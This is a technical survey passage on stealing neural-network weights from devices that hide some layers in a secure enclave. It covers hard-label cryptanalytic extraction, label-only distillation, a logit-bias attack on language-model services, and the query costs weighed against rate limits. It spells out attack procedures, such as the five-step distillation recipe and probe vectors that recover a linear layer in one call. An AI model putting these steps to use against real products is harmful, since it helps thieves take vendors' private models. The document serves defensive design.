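In the early 1990s, Eric Baum described an algorithm that could provably learn networks of up to four neurons from the labels of chosen inputs. Most later extraction work assumed the attacker could see full scores, and several groups, including Jagielski's in 2019, Carlini's in 2020 and Canales-Martínez's in 2023, named hard labels as a defense.

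In 2024, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* described the first attack to overcome that defense. The attack works much like the toy example. The attacker collects points on the border, measures the border's direction at each one, and looks for pieces of the border where only one neuron in a layer is on. For n hidden neurons, n + 1 suitable pieces are enough to recover all the weights and biases.

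The attacker can't see which neurons are on along a given piece, so the attack tries combinations of pieces and discards copies that contradict the labels. With k hidden layers, this takes about

n · 2^(n² + n + k)

operations. For one hidden layer of four neurons, that is about 8 million. For eight neurons it is about 8 × 10²².

The table shows the most precise results. The error is an upper limit on the difference between the copy's output and the original's, after rescaling.

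| Inputs–hidden neurons–output | Weights from | Parameters | Queries | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,120–4–1 | Random numbers | 100,489 | 107 million | 0.00012 |
| 1,024–2–2–1 | Random numbers | 2,059 | 5.9 million | 0.00005 |
| 784–2–1 | Training on pairs of digits | 1,573 | 1.3 million | At most 0.00024 |
| 3,072–2–1 | Training on pairs of photo classes | 6,149 | About 5 million | At most 0.0002 |

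Each attack finished within several hours on a single processor core. The parameter counts make the networks look larger than they are, because nearly all the weights connect thousands of inputs to two or four neurons. The method also handles only two classes.

Later papers describe the number of queries as polynomial, meaning it grows as a fixed power of the network's size. But in the researchers' own analysis, the number doubles with every additional hidden neuron, because they collect enough border points to cover the possible on–off patterns.

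The attack must locate borders very precisely. On a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons, locating the border to within 10⁻¹² left a possible error of 0.07, and locating it to within 10⁻¹⁴ reduced that error to 0.00007. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so if a network computes in 32 bits, the attacker could not locate the border nearly that precisely by repeated halving.

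### Using the bends

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues avoid the search over combinations by using the bends, which are critical points that also lie on a border (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024).

If the toy network has a third class, "bird", with the score 2a₁ + 3a₂ − 4, the border between cat and bird bends at (3, 6), where the first neuron switches, and at (3, 2), where the second does. The first neuron's threshold therefore passes through (−2/3, −4/3) and (3, 6), so it is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. The second neuron's threshold passes through (1, 0) and (3, 2), so it is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. Two bends per neuron are enough to find both signatures.

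With only two inputs, any two bends lie on some line, so the attacker has to guess which ones come from the same neuron. More inputs remove the guesswork. With three, two flat pieces of border meet along a line, and the neuron's threshold is a plane containing that line. Many planes contain the same line, but a second line from the same neuron fixes which one it is. Lines from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can sort the bends by neuron.

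The algebra is close to that of the attack on scores, where subtracting the slopes on the two sides of a crease leaves a multiple of the neuron's weights w. Labels give the directions of the two slopes, m₁ and m₂, but not their lengths. The attacker therefore knows only that

w = s·m₁ − t·m₂

for some unknown s and t. Another bend gives a second equation of this kind, and w is the one direction that satisfies both.

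To find a bend, the attacker repeatedly halves the distance between two inputs with different labels until they reach the border, finds another border point nearby, and follows the straight line through both points. When the labels show that the line has left the border, the border has bent. To measure a piece's direction, the attacker steps a small distance off the border along one input coordinate and searches for the step along another coordinate that returns to it. The ratio of the two steps gives the ratio of the slopes along those coordinates. For a network with 3,072 input coordinates, measuring one piece takes 3,071 of these searches.

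The attack infers a neuron's sign from how soon the decision boundary bends again on each side of the neuron's threshold. On the side where the neuron is on, its changing output adds to the changes in later layers, so later neurons tend to reach their thresholds and bend the boundary sooner. The effect is modest. In the third layer of the tested network, later neurons changed faster on the correct side at 82% of bends for the average target neuron and at 59% for the worst. The attack therefore takes a majority vote over at least 100 or 1,000 bends per neuron, depending on the layer.

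That network had 935,370 parameters, with 832 hidden neurons in four layers, and classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 52% accuracy. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a graphics card, and they usually matched the true ones to 18 bits or more, or within about four parts in a million. Recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours, and all 832 were correct after a second run for 13 doubtful neurons. The earlier label-only attack would have had to try about 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations.

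These figures leave out much of the work. Carlini and colleagues computed the border's slopes from the known weights instead of measuring them through labels. They left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they estimate would take weeks with a simple method because it requires comparing about a million bends in pairs. They also gave the attack on each layer a perfect copy of the layers before it, and supplied the bends and slopes for the sign step. The experiment shows that the steps work on a network of this size, but not that an attacker with only labels could complete them.

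### Neurons that almost never switch off

The number of bends the attack needs depends on how often each neuron switches on and off. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network required a few thousand bends, while later layers could require millions because some neurons were almost always off.

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer to recognize clothing and handwritten digits, then fed them normally distributed inputs. In each layer, they found the neuron least likely to be on and the neuron least likely to be off. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth, which they argue undermines the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time.

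They also collected a million bends and found that a neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is on. If a neuron is off for only one input in a billion, a search through a million bends will almost certainly miss it.

A neuron that stays on or stays off for every input produces no bend, so no number of queries will find one. The copy can leave out a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on keeps sending its sum to the next layer. Without that sum, every signature in the next layer is missing an input, and the error remains even with perfect arithmetic, so a single always-on neuron can block the attack.

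The same paper offers a workaround, cross-layer extraction, which gets the missing weights from bends in the next layer. The algebra shows why this is possible. Let h be the activations entering a layer, and let u = w·h + b be the output of a neuron in it that is always on. A neuron in the next layer computes

v·a + k·u + c = v·a + (k·w)·h + a constant,

where a holds the layer's other activations. Its threshold therefore depends on h through a multiple of the missing weights w, and every neuron in the next layer adds its own multiple of the same w. If several neurons are always on, the attacker may recover only combinations of their weights, but for neurons that behave linearly the combinations serve just as well.

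The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neurons that seemed always on or always off stay that way. Ito and colleagues consider this the best an attacker can do with the available information, since inputs that switch one of those neurons are exponentially rare.

The objection matters little at an enclave boundary, where only the hidden layers inside the enclave count. If the enclave holds only two or three layers, the attack stays in the range where most neurons switch often. Hiding a long run of layers at the end of the network would make the attack harder, but a small enclave has little room for them.

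### Complete attacks using only labels

Finding signs was still the hardest step with real labels. The attacker had to follow the border from bend to bend, and a small error in its measured direction could look like a bend. Long steps could miss a real bend, while short steps used more queries. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaces this border-following with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected.

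At each bend, the border has one direction where the neuron is on and another where it is off. The on-side direction contains an extra component along the neuron's weights. That component can point either way, so its average doesn't identify the on side, but it makes the cosine of the angle between the border's direction and the neuron's signature vary more from bend to bend. The attacker measures this cosine on both sides of many bends and takes the side where it varies more to be the on side.

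Trained networks complicate the comparison because their neurons' weights tend to cluster in certain directions. The method corrects for this using the signatures of the other neurons in the layer. Under the paper's approximations, if half the neurons in a 128-wide layer are on and the earlier layers let the input vary in 64 directions, the cosine's typical size is about 0.125 on the off side and 0.22 on the on side.

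With 50 bends per neuron, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 of a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The count excludes neurons that were always on or always off. The method needs no extra queries if the attacker has already collected enough bends for the signatures.

Ito and colleagues then ran the whole attack using only labels on networks trained to recognize digits and clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They had to reject false signatures, some of which arose because several bends can lie on the same flat piece of border, and the sorting test can mistake that piece for a neuron's threshold. For weights that the bends did not determine, they searched for more informative bends and used cross-layer extraction.

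Every copy gave the same label as its original on over 98% of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were normally distributed random numbers, not pictures, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the copies would match on the product's actual task. The networks have 784 input values, ten classes and only about 14,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer.

Carlini's group has since added a complete label-only attack to an updated version of their paper. According to Ito and colleagues, the attack targeted an artificial, untrained network built to make the signs easier to find.

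### When labels turn back into scores

The owner doesn't need this geometry if they can adjust the scores before the enclave picks a winner. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack of this kind on language-model services that let users add a bias to any token's score. The service only has to return the winning token, not probabilities.

In the toy network, the cat and dog scores are 5 and 3.5. If the owner adds 1.4 to the dog score, the label stays "cat". If the owner adds 1.6, it becomes "dog". Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values leads to 1.5, the gap between the scores. If the bias can vary over a range of 200, 20 queries give a gap to within about 0.0002. The owner can repeat this for every class or token to find all the scores, apart from a single constant added to all of them.

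The vendor then has to defend the enclave as if it released numerical scores. If the enclave holds only a final linear layer with 512 input features, 513 input vectors and their recovered score gaps are enough for a regression attack. If the layer's inputs are also hidden from the attacker, they can still find its width from the score lists. A final layer with 768 input features produces score lists that vary in at most 768 directions, even if each list has 50,257 scores. An attacker who collects more than 768 suitable lists can count these directions and recover the layer up to an unknown linear transformation of its inputs.

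Random sampling can also leak scores. Language models often sample the next token in proportion to its probability. With scores of 5 and 3.5, an enclave that samples this way would return "cat" about 82% of the time, and repeating the input 10,000 times would reveal the gap between the scores to within about 0.03. To be truly label-only, an enclave must ignore biases supplied from outside and either always return the top class or reuse the same random choice whenever an input repeats.

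### What lies beyond these attacks

The label-only attacks on hidden layers all assume a fully connected ReLU network, a known architecture, unrestricted real-valued inputs and precise arithmetic. None of the experiments above recovers the hidden layers of a large modern network from labels. The language models that vendors want to run on phones have billions of parameters, and many use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which leave no sharp bends in the border for these attacks to find.

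But a shielded block is much smaller than the full model. A ReLU block with 512 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten classes has 267,786 parameters, fewer than the CIFAR-10 network, and only one hidden layer. If the attacker needs about 5,000 bends and measures the border on both sides of each, using 40 halvings for each of the 512 inputs, the attack takes roughly 200 million labels. No published experiment above completes an attack on a block this wide from labels alone, but the obstacles found so far, such as neurons that never switch and errors that grow from layer to layer, mostly concern deeper networks.

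## Training a copy from labels alone

Recovering a model's exact weights from labels has so far worked only on small ReLU networks. An attacker who just wants a working product can instead train a copy on the labels, which is called label-only distillation. This works with any activation function because it doesn't require finding the bends that ReLUs create.

### The attack on a divided network

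Li and colleagues, who designed TEESlice, describe the attack on a network whose layers are partly open:

1. Work out the architecture from the open layers and the network's answers.
2. Download a public pre-trained network with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. Copy the open layers into it. The hidden positions keep their public weights.
4. Run unlabeled inputs through the device and record the label for each.
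5. Train the patched network on those pairs until its answers match.

In the toy network, after step 3 the attacker has layers 1 and 3 exactly and a public stand-in for layer 2, so training has to correct only the stand-in.

Step 4 was short in their experiments. A limit of 1% of the training set gives the attacker fewer than 500 labels for CIFAR-10, and fewer than five per class for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

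### What a label is worth

For the toy network's input (1, 2), the scores 5 and 3.5 correspond to probabilities of 82% for cat and 18% for dog. An attacker who sees the probabilities trains the copy toward 82% for cat, which indicates how near the input is to the border between the classes. With only the label "cat", the attacker trains the copy toward 100% and needs other inputs to locate the border.

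A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 1,660 bits. ResNet18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights. The labels can't determine that many weights, so the copy's quality depends mostly on what the attacker already has.

Suppose the enclave holds only the last layer of a two-class network. The layer takes 512 normally distributed features, which the owner can read, and its decision boundary passes through zero. The differences between the two class scores on 513 inputs are enough for an exact copy. The table shows how many labels a least-squares fit on random inputs needs to copy the same layer.

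| Agreement with the original on new inputs | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 3,300 |
| 95% | 12,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 |

Least squares wastes information here, because the labels contain no errors. Methods that exploit this need very roughly 26,000 labels to reach 99%, and an attacker who chooses inputs by repeated halving gets a nearly exact layer from about 20,000. Hard labels therefore double the number of queries needed for a rough copy and multiply it by about 40 or 50 for a close one. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that probabilities rounded to two decimal places still produced much better copies than labels did. Li and colleagues gave every attacker only labels, so their results can't show how much scores would have helped.

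Apps commonly display only a label. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), the conference version of the TEESlice paper, surveys apps for eight tasks, such as reading text and recognizing faces. All 24 entries, which cover 20 different apps, return only a label. But the phone's owner can read whatever the network passes to the app, which may include the scores.

### Five ways of dividing a network

Li and colleagues sorted earlier designs into five families and attacked one design from each, using the settings its designers recommended. They tested the image networks AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19 on the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and UTKFace (faces in four classes).

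The table averages their results over the 20 combinations. Transfer is the share of pictures altered to fool the copy that also fooled the original.

| Design | Inside the enclave | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | Nothing | 85.1% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 80.5% | 87.6% | 99.7% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 77.5% | 84.6% | Unreliable |
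| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLUs | 72.1% | 76.8% | 88.3% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the rest rescaled | 77.7% | 82.4% | 97.3% |
| ShadowNet | The ReLUs; convolutions disguised | 81.4% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| TEESlice | Privately trained slices, and the nonlinear layers | 29.4% | 29.6% | 12.0% |
| Black-box baseline | Everything | 23.8% | 23.9% | 15.4% |

Serdab's published transfer figures are identical to its fidelity figures in all 20 cases, which looks like a copying mistake.

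Against all five earlier designs, the attacker's results were usually much closer to those against an unprotected network than to the black-box baseline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 93.94% against Serdab, 95.91% with no shielding and 19.88% against the fully enclosed network. There were a few exceptions. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, copies reached only 30.88% against Serdab and 14.31% against Magnitude, though the copy reached 91.03% against ShadowNet.

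ShadowNet did worst because the attacker could remove its disguise before requesting any labels, by subtracting filters from one another. The added random filters vary about 100 times as much as real ones, so the attack in *No Privacy Left Outside* keeps the differences with a variance below 0.01. Matching the recovered filters to the public network put more than 95% of them in the right position. The paper's description of ShadowNet omits the secret number that multiplies each filter, so against the full design the attacker would have to match filters by direction instead of distance.

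An attacker can do more than these results show, because the attack ignores the activations at the boundary. Serdab's four hidden layers release a full list of numbers for every input, and DarkneTZ's hidden layer receives such a list. An attacker who recorded those numbers would learn far more from each query than from a label alone.

The baseline has the opposite problem. Copies of a fully enclosed VGG19 reached 10.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. Jagielski and colleagues' copy reached 87.98% on the same dataset, though their attacker had better data and more informative answers. One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The conference version lists a starting value of 0.1 for the stealing experiments. If the baseline copies also used that value, it could have erased much of what the public weights contained. A copy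 that started with most of the original's weights would have been less affected, because it would have made few errors and its weights would have changed little.

In the published results, copies of the five designs are 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the baseline copies. These ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because a stronger attacker would make more accurate baseline copies. The five designs would still be weak, because their copies already come close to the original.

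### Why public networks undid the earlier designs

DarkneTZ and Magnitude tested their defenses against attackers who started without a public network or public data. Such an attacker has to learn the hidden layers from scratch, which takes far more than a few hundred labels. An attacker who starts from the public network has less to learn, because the vendor's private training usually only adjusted that network's weights.

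Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to vendors training the network on private data before dividing it. This training changes every layer, so the open layers carry private information wherever the vendor divides the network. In TEESlice, the vendor divides first. A public network, ResNet18 in the experiments, stays frozen and runs on the graphics card. The vendor trains small added layers called slices, each 18 times smaller than the layer it supplements, on the private data. Training also gives each slice an importance score. The vendor repeatedly deletes the least important slices and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. The remaining slices run inside the enclave on the user's device.

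The slices needed an average of 3.44% of the network's computation. Excluding AlexNet, which gained accuracy from its larger replacement, the relative accuracy loss averaged 0.34%. An earlier design, eNNclave, also combined a public network with private last layers, but its average loss in the same tests was 34%. On a desktop with an SGX enclave and a graphics card, TEESlice processed 40 to 86 pictures a second, compared with 1.3 to 7.7 for a network run entirely inside the enclave.

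TEESlice masks everything it sends out, so it needs a steady supply of single-use masks. Reviewers of the conference version worried that the supply might run out, and the designers replied that the vendor could send a new batch when fewer than 5% remained.

TEESlice's copies were slightly better than the baseline copies, but the copy's architecture mattered as much. For AlexNet on STL-10, an attacker who knew only the public backbone reached 32.75%, while one who used AlexNet itself reached 17.14%. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the baseline on CIFAR-100 with budgets of 50 to 30,000 labels.

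### Hiding more layers while the attacker still gets only labels

Li and colleagues also kept the label-only attack the same and moved more of each network into the enclave until the copy was no better than the black-box baseline. They left out ShadowNet, whose hidden share can't be adjusted, and tested the other four designs on 20 combinations each. In 55 of these 80 cases, the entire network had to go inside the enclave.

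| What the enclave hides first | Average share of computation needed to match the baseline |
|---|---|
| Deepest layers | 82.7% |
| Shallowest layers | 93.5% |
| Largest weights | 82.2% |
| Random layers | 97.0% |

The required share was hard to predict. Hiding AlexNet's deepest layers first required a share of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 39.44% on STL-10. Hiding ResNet34's largest weights worked at 5.22% on UTKFace.

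These experiments also put an upper limit on how much of the protection can come from hard labels. In the DarkneTZ test, only the last layer was hidden. With full scores, the attacker could at best have copied that layer exactly and matched the unprotected network's 85.1% average. The label-only copies averaged 80.5%, so withholding the scores lowered the attacker's average by at most about 5 points. Hiding the rest of the network lowered it by another 57 points.

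### Choosing the layers by simulated attack

Sun and colleagues disagree that an ordinarily trained network needs so much hiding. Their TensorShield picks individual tensors, meaning one layer's table of weights, wherever they lie in the network. It gives each tensor this value:

average over its weights of (gradient × latest update) × (1 − similarity of attention maps).

The first factor estimates how much each weight contributed to learning the task. The second compares heat maps of the image regions that drive decisions in the vendor's network and in the public one. If the maps match, the attacker can get the same ability from the public network, so hiding that tensor adds little protection.

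The vendor then hides the highest-ranked tensors and simulates the label-only attack. To save time, the vendor measures how quickly the copy's training error falls in about the first 20 passes over the data instead of running all 100. The vendor stops when the copy's accuracy is within 1% of what full shielding allows.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough. Hiding the four deepest layers, as in DarkneTZ, covered over 85% of the weights but was not enough. Across four networks and four datasets, the copies were on average 1.03 times as accurate as copies of a fully enclosed network.

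The two groups measure hiding differently. In a network like ResNet18, the number of channels doubles when the image's height and width halve, so a convolution after this change has about four times as many weights as one before it but does about the same amount of computation. Hiding 85% of the weights can therefore leave most of the computation outside the enclave, so the failure of hiding the deep layers fits Li and colleagues' results.

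The main disagreement is over whether protecting a small set of ordinarily trained weights can be enough. Li and colleagues tried only fixed selection rules, which would miss a mixture of shallow and deep tensors. With TensorShield, the vendor keeps adding tensors until a particular simulated attack fails. Sun and colleagues then evaluate the result with the same kind of attack, so their 1.03 figure shows that the selection works as intended but is little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker with more labels or a better training method. The argument for TEESlice is stronger because its open layers were never trained on private data. TensorShield has the practical advantage that a vendor can apply it to an already trained network.

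### Is a low-fidelity copy harmless?

A copy's fidelity is higher when it repeats the original's mistakes, but a thief selling a rival app has no reason to want those mistakes. One ResNet34 copy, made against SOTER on CIFAR-10, disagreed with the original on 6.3% of test pictures but was more accurate, at 93.10% compared with 91.11%.

A copy also doesn't need high fidelity to help an attacker fool the original. The AlexNet copy made against DarkneTZ on CIFAR-100 agreed with the original on only 52.47% of test pictures, but 95.15% of the pictures slightly altered to fool the copy also fooled the original. This is probably because of shared weights, since the copy contained every layer of the original except the last. *No Privacy Left Outside* also reports that altered pictures fooled the original most often when they were made using copies with the same architecture.

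Fidelity is least informative when a thief wants a base for further training. Developers who adapt an image network to a new task usually discard its last layer and train a new one. DarkneTZ, as tested, hides only the original last layer, so a thief could take the open layers without making any queries, and the copy's fidelity on the old task would be irrelevant.

Copies made at the black-box level had 24% fidelity and 15% transfer, so they were of little use for the original task or for fooling the original model. But they were trained on fewer than 500 labels, with a method that may have been poor.

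### When the label is a token

A language model's labels are the tokens it returns, and one reply contains many of them. An attacker who collects 500 replies of 200 tokens has 100,000 labels, while 500 queries to an image classifier give 500. Each GPT-2 token carries at most 15.6 bits because the model chooses among 50,257 possible tokens, but most tokens in a fluent reply are predictable and carry much less.

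Zhao and colleagues cite research that roughly matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model with minimal resources, and later work that reduced the cost with better prompts. This is evidence that a copy can be useful, but not that it gives the same answers as the original or has the same weights.

There is little evidence on divided language models. Li and colleagues attacked BART, a text model, but on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. The copy scored 50.92% against both TEESlice and the black-box baseline, and 92.55% with no shielding. Random guessing would score about 50%, so this attack was too weak to show whether one defense is better than the other. For their extension to large language models, they measured accuracy and hidden computation on vision transformers and reported no copying attack. Sun and colleagues leave language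 models to future work.

The private slices could be easier to copy because they are small. The smaller vision transformers that Li and colleagues used have 12 blocks and are 768 values wide, like the smallest GPT-2. In these models, they started with 24 slices of 6,144 weights each, or 147,456 in total. If a vendor hid that many weights in a language model, 100,000 tokens could carry at most about 10 bits per hidden weight. In practice they would carry less, but the attacker would already have the public network around the slices and would need to learn only what private training had added.

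## Query counts against rate limits

A rate limit caps how many inputs the device's owner can send through the hidden layers, either per day or over the life of the device. Unlike rounding or noise, it leaves every answer exact. Its protection depends on how many queries an attack needs. Researchers publish those counts from attacks on networks running on their own computers, with no rate limit. Carlini and colleagues extracted their 100,480-parameter network in under an hour, or more than 800 queries a second. At one query a second, the same attack would take 34 days.

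### Published counts and the time they take

The table converts published query counts into time at one query a second and at 30 a second, the frame rate of ordinary video. Its sources include two papers not yet discussed. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked networks that return only labels. One target was the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, which have about 2,600 weights and biases. Truong (2021), in *Protecting Model Confidentiality for Machine Learning as a Service*, trained copies without real pictures. A generator network produces inputs on which the copy and the original disagree, and the copy trains on the original's answers.

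| Source | Target | Output seen | Queries | Result | At 1 a second | At 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 4,020 parameters | Exact score | 370,000 | Output within 2⁻⁴⁰ | 4.3 days | 3.4 hours |
| Carlini and colleagues | 100,480 parameters | Exact score | 3.0 million | Output within 2⁻²⁵ | 34 days | 27 hours |
| Noman and colleagues | 3,281 parameters | Score rounded to 32 bits | 7.7 million | Average error 12% | 89 days | 3 days |
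| Noman and colleagues | 3,281 parameters | Score rounded to 18 bits | 12.2 million | Average error 35% | 141 days | 4.7 days |
| Truong | Classifier for SVHN, photographed digits | Probabilities | 2 million | 99% of the original's accuracy | 23 days | 19 hours |
| Truong | Classifier for CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 20 million | 92% of the original's accuracy | 231 days | 7.7 days |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 100,489 parameters, four hidden neurons | Label | 107 million | Output within 0.00012, after rescaling | 3.4 years | 41 days |
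| Chen and colleagues | First layer only, 4,160 parameters | Label | 21 million | Weights within 2⁻⁴⁴ | 239 days | 8 days |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5 convolutions | Label | 2.1 billion | Weights within 2⁻³⁶ | 66 years | 2.2 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Four hidden layers, 13,546 parameters | Label | 5.3 billion | At least 98% of labels match | 169 years | 5.6 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers, 14,090 parameters | Label | 106 billion | At least 99% of labels match | 3,300 years | 110 years |

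The rounded-output rows stop at 18 bits because the attack on that network failed below that. Noman and colleagues used 31.5 million queries at 16 bits and 47.8 million at 8 bits without getting a usable copy. At one query a second, the 8-bit attempt would take a year and a half, but because it failed, it doesn't show how long a successful attack would take. They suggest pairing rounding with rate limits or query auditing, since their attack needs so many queries.

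An attacker needs more queries when the model returns only labels than when it returns scores. An earlier attack on the same LeNet-5 layers used full scores and took 164 million queries, about a thirteenth as many as the label-only attack. Deeper layers also take more queries. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues needed 21 million labels for the first layer and 1.8 billion for the second. In the third, they recovered only 26 of the 64 neurons with 4.9 billion labels. Neurons that almost never switch make this worse, and Ito and colleagues found that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. If a neuron switches on one input in a billion, an attacker sending one random query a second would need about 32 years to observe it.

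An enclave usually hides only a few layers, so a designer should plan for the lower query counts. The earlier estimate for a ReLU block with 512 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten classes was 200 million labels, assuming 5,000 bends in the border between classes. Chen and colleagues used about 6,000 queries per bend on a network with 64 inputs, and Ito and colleagues used about 265,000 on networks with 784. If queries per bend grow in proportion to the number of inputs, the 512-input block would need between 240 million and 870 million labels. That is more than the earlier estimate, and would take three to eleven months at 30 queries a second.

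These counts are upper limits that better methods can lower. Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with another from the same year on a network with 210 parameters. The other attack took about 4.2 million queries, while theirs took 65,536 and was far more accurate. A vendor who had set a lifetime cap just under 4.2 million queries would have lost that protection within months.

Computing time also used to slow label-only attacks, because sorting the bends by neuron could take weeks. Chen and colleagues sort them with a much faster test. They recovered the second layer of their 64-wide network in 4.2 hours and estimate that the older method would have needed about 1,480. Their LeNet-5 attack finished in 12.65 hours, averaging about 46,000 queries a second. For an attacker with that method, the main remaining obstacle is the enclave's limit on queries.

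### How fast the enclave answers, and what users need

A slow enclave limits how fast an attacker can query the model. At the fastest speeds Li and colleagues measured on a desktop, three million queries would take 4.5 days on an image network running entirely inside an enclave and under ten hours on TEESlice. Vendors want fast enclaves, but any speedup makes the attacker's queries equally faster. Truong found that an unmodified network could run up to 26 times slower inside an enclave, and reduced the slowdown to between 1.09 and 2 times by processing convolutions in strips and compressing the weights.

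The attacker can also skip most of the network by sending activations straight to the shielded block at the boundary. A block of two 512 × 512 layers takes only about 525,000 multiplications. A processor core doing a billion multiplications a second, a modest rate for a phone, would run it about 1,900 times a second if crossing the boundary took no time. Three million queries would then take 26 minutes. The enclave therefore needs to impose a deliberate rate limit on a small block.

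That limit has to leave room for honest use, which varies widely. Someone might unlock a phone with their face 100 times a day, and a cap of 1,000 queries a day would not affect them. An app that labels live video needs 30 answers a second, or 216,000 a day if it runs for two hours. The next table applies caps of 1,000 and 216,000 queries a day to the same attacks.

| Attack | Queries | Cap of 1,000 a day | Cap of 216,000 a day |
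|---|---|---|---|
| Training a copy from a public network and 500 labels | 500 | Half a day | 17 seconds |
| Exact scores, 4,020 parameters | 370,000 | 1 year | 1.7 days |
| Copying without data, SVHN | 2 million | 5.5 years | 9 days |
| Exact scores, 100,480 parameters | 3.0 million | 8 years | 2 weeks |
| Labels, first layer of 64 neurons | 21 million | 57 years | 3 months |
| Labels, LeNet-5 convolutions | 2.1 billion | 5,700 years | 26 years |

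Under the cap, each of the last four attacks in the table would take more than five years against the face-unlocking app, which is longer than many people keep a phone. The 4,020-parameter extraction would take only a year, and the 500-label attack half a day. Li and colleagues ran the 500-label attack against five divided networks and made copies nearly as accurate as the originals. Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 queries for their CIFAR-10 copy, though their attacker had the training pictures and saw probabilities.

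The difference between 250 queries and 20 million comes mostly from the attacker's data. Truong tested this by copying a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate, using images from other datasets. With CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger set of photographs as CIFAR-10, the copy reached 93.5% accuracy. With SVHN it reached at most 66.6%, and with handwritten digits only 37.2%. An SVHN classifier was much easier to copy, and a copy trained on its answers to random inputs reached over 84%. A query cap therefore protects best when the task is hard and similar data are difficult to find, as with rare medical images.

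### Many equations from one inference

All the times above assume that one query gives one answer. Regression on an exposed linear layer escapes this, because a single inference can contain thousands of input–output pairs. A language model's feed-forward layers process each token separately, with the same weights for every token. Its attention layers also begin with linear steps that work this way. A text of T tokens therefore gives T pairs for each of these layers, and a layer with d inputs needs d + 1 pairs. The number of inferences is about

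(d + 1) / T, rounded up.

Llama-3-8B passes vectors of 4,096 values between its blocks. An attacker needs 4,097 input-output pairs to recover a linear layer that takes one of these vectors as input, and a single prompt of 4,097 tokens could supply them. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, has 196 patches per picture and 768 values per patch, so four pictures are enough. One picture may be enough for a convolutional layer.

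This works only if the activations are varied enough. With the 16-fold margin that Li, Wang and colleagues used against nearly redundant equations, the attack would take 65,536 tokens, or 66 texts of 1,000 tokens. If the enclave accepts any vectors, the owner can avoid the problem by filling the token positions of a single call with a zero vector and 4,096 vectors that each contain one 1 and zeros elsewhere. The reply then contains the bias and every column of weights.

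An enclave that counts calls would record that theft as one query, so it has to count vectors instead. It also has to count vectors against cryptanalytic extraction when the shielded block treats each token separately, because each position can carry its own probe. An attack that needs three million probes would then fit into about 3,000 calls of 1,000 tokens, or 50 minutes at one call a second.

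A rate limit that counts vectors still lets the owner collect data through ordinary use. Suppose the vendor allows 10,000 tokens a day, enough for a few long conversations with an assistant. The owner can record the exposed activations without ever sending an unusual query, and collect 4,097 pairs in under half a day and 65,536 in a week. Any limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent the owner from using the product.

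Combining the rate limit with rounding helps only against an attacker who needs a precise copy. With outputs of typical size 1 and 4-bit rounding over the range from −8 to 8, recovering the 4,096-input layer to within 1% takes about 3.4 million varied input-output pairs, or 11 months at 10,000 tokens a day. But a copy whose outputs have only as much error as the rounded outputs the product already uses takes about 8,200 pairs, less than one day's allowance.

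### Who keeps the count

A company that serves a model from its own computers keeps the query count out of customers' reach, and Zhao and colleagues note that such companies typically charge for each query. Truong points out that the number of queries determines the cost of an attack unless the model is available offline, for instance on a device. If the model runs on a phone, the phone's owner pays only for electricity, and the enclave has to enforce any query limit.

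An enclave that saves its query count in the phone's storage needs a way to detect old copies of the file. Otherwise, the owner can copy an encrypted, signed file that records 0 queries, use up the day's queries and put the copy back, and the signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the enclave stores the value of a hardware counter in the file and rejects any file with an older value. The counter can only go up, and the operating system cannot rewind it. Some chips include such a counter, and the flash storage in many phones has a small area that rejects replayed writes.

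The enclave can reserve queries in blocks, because updating the hardware counter for every query would be slow and would wear it out. It records 1,000 queries as used, answers up to 1,000 while keeping count in memory, and then reserves the next block. If the owner cuts the power partway through a block, its unused queries are lost, so restarting never gives the owner extra queries.

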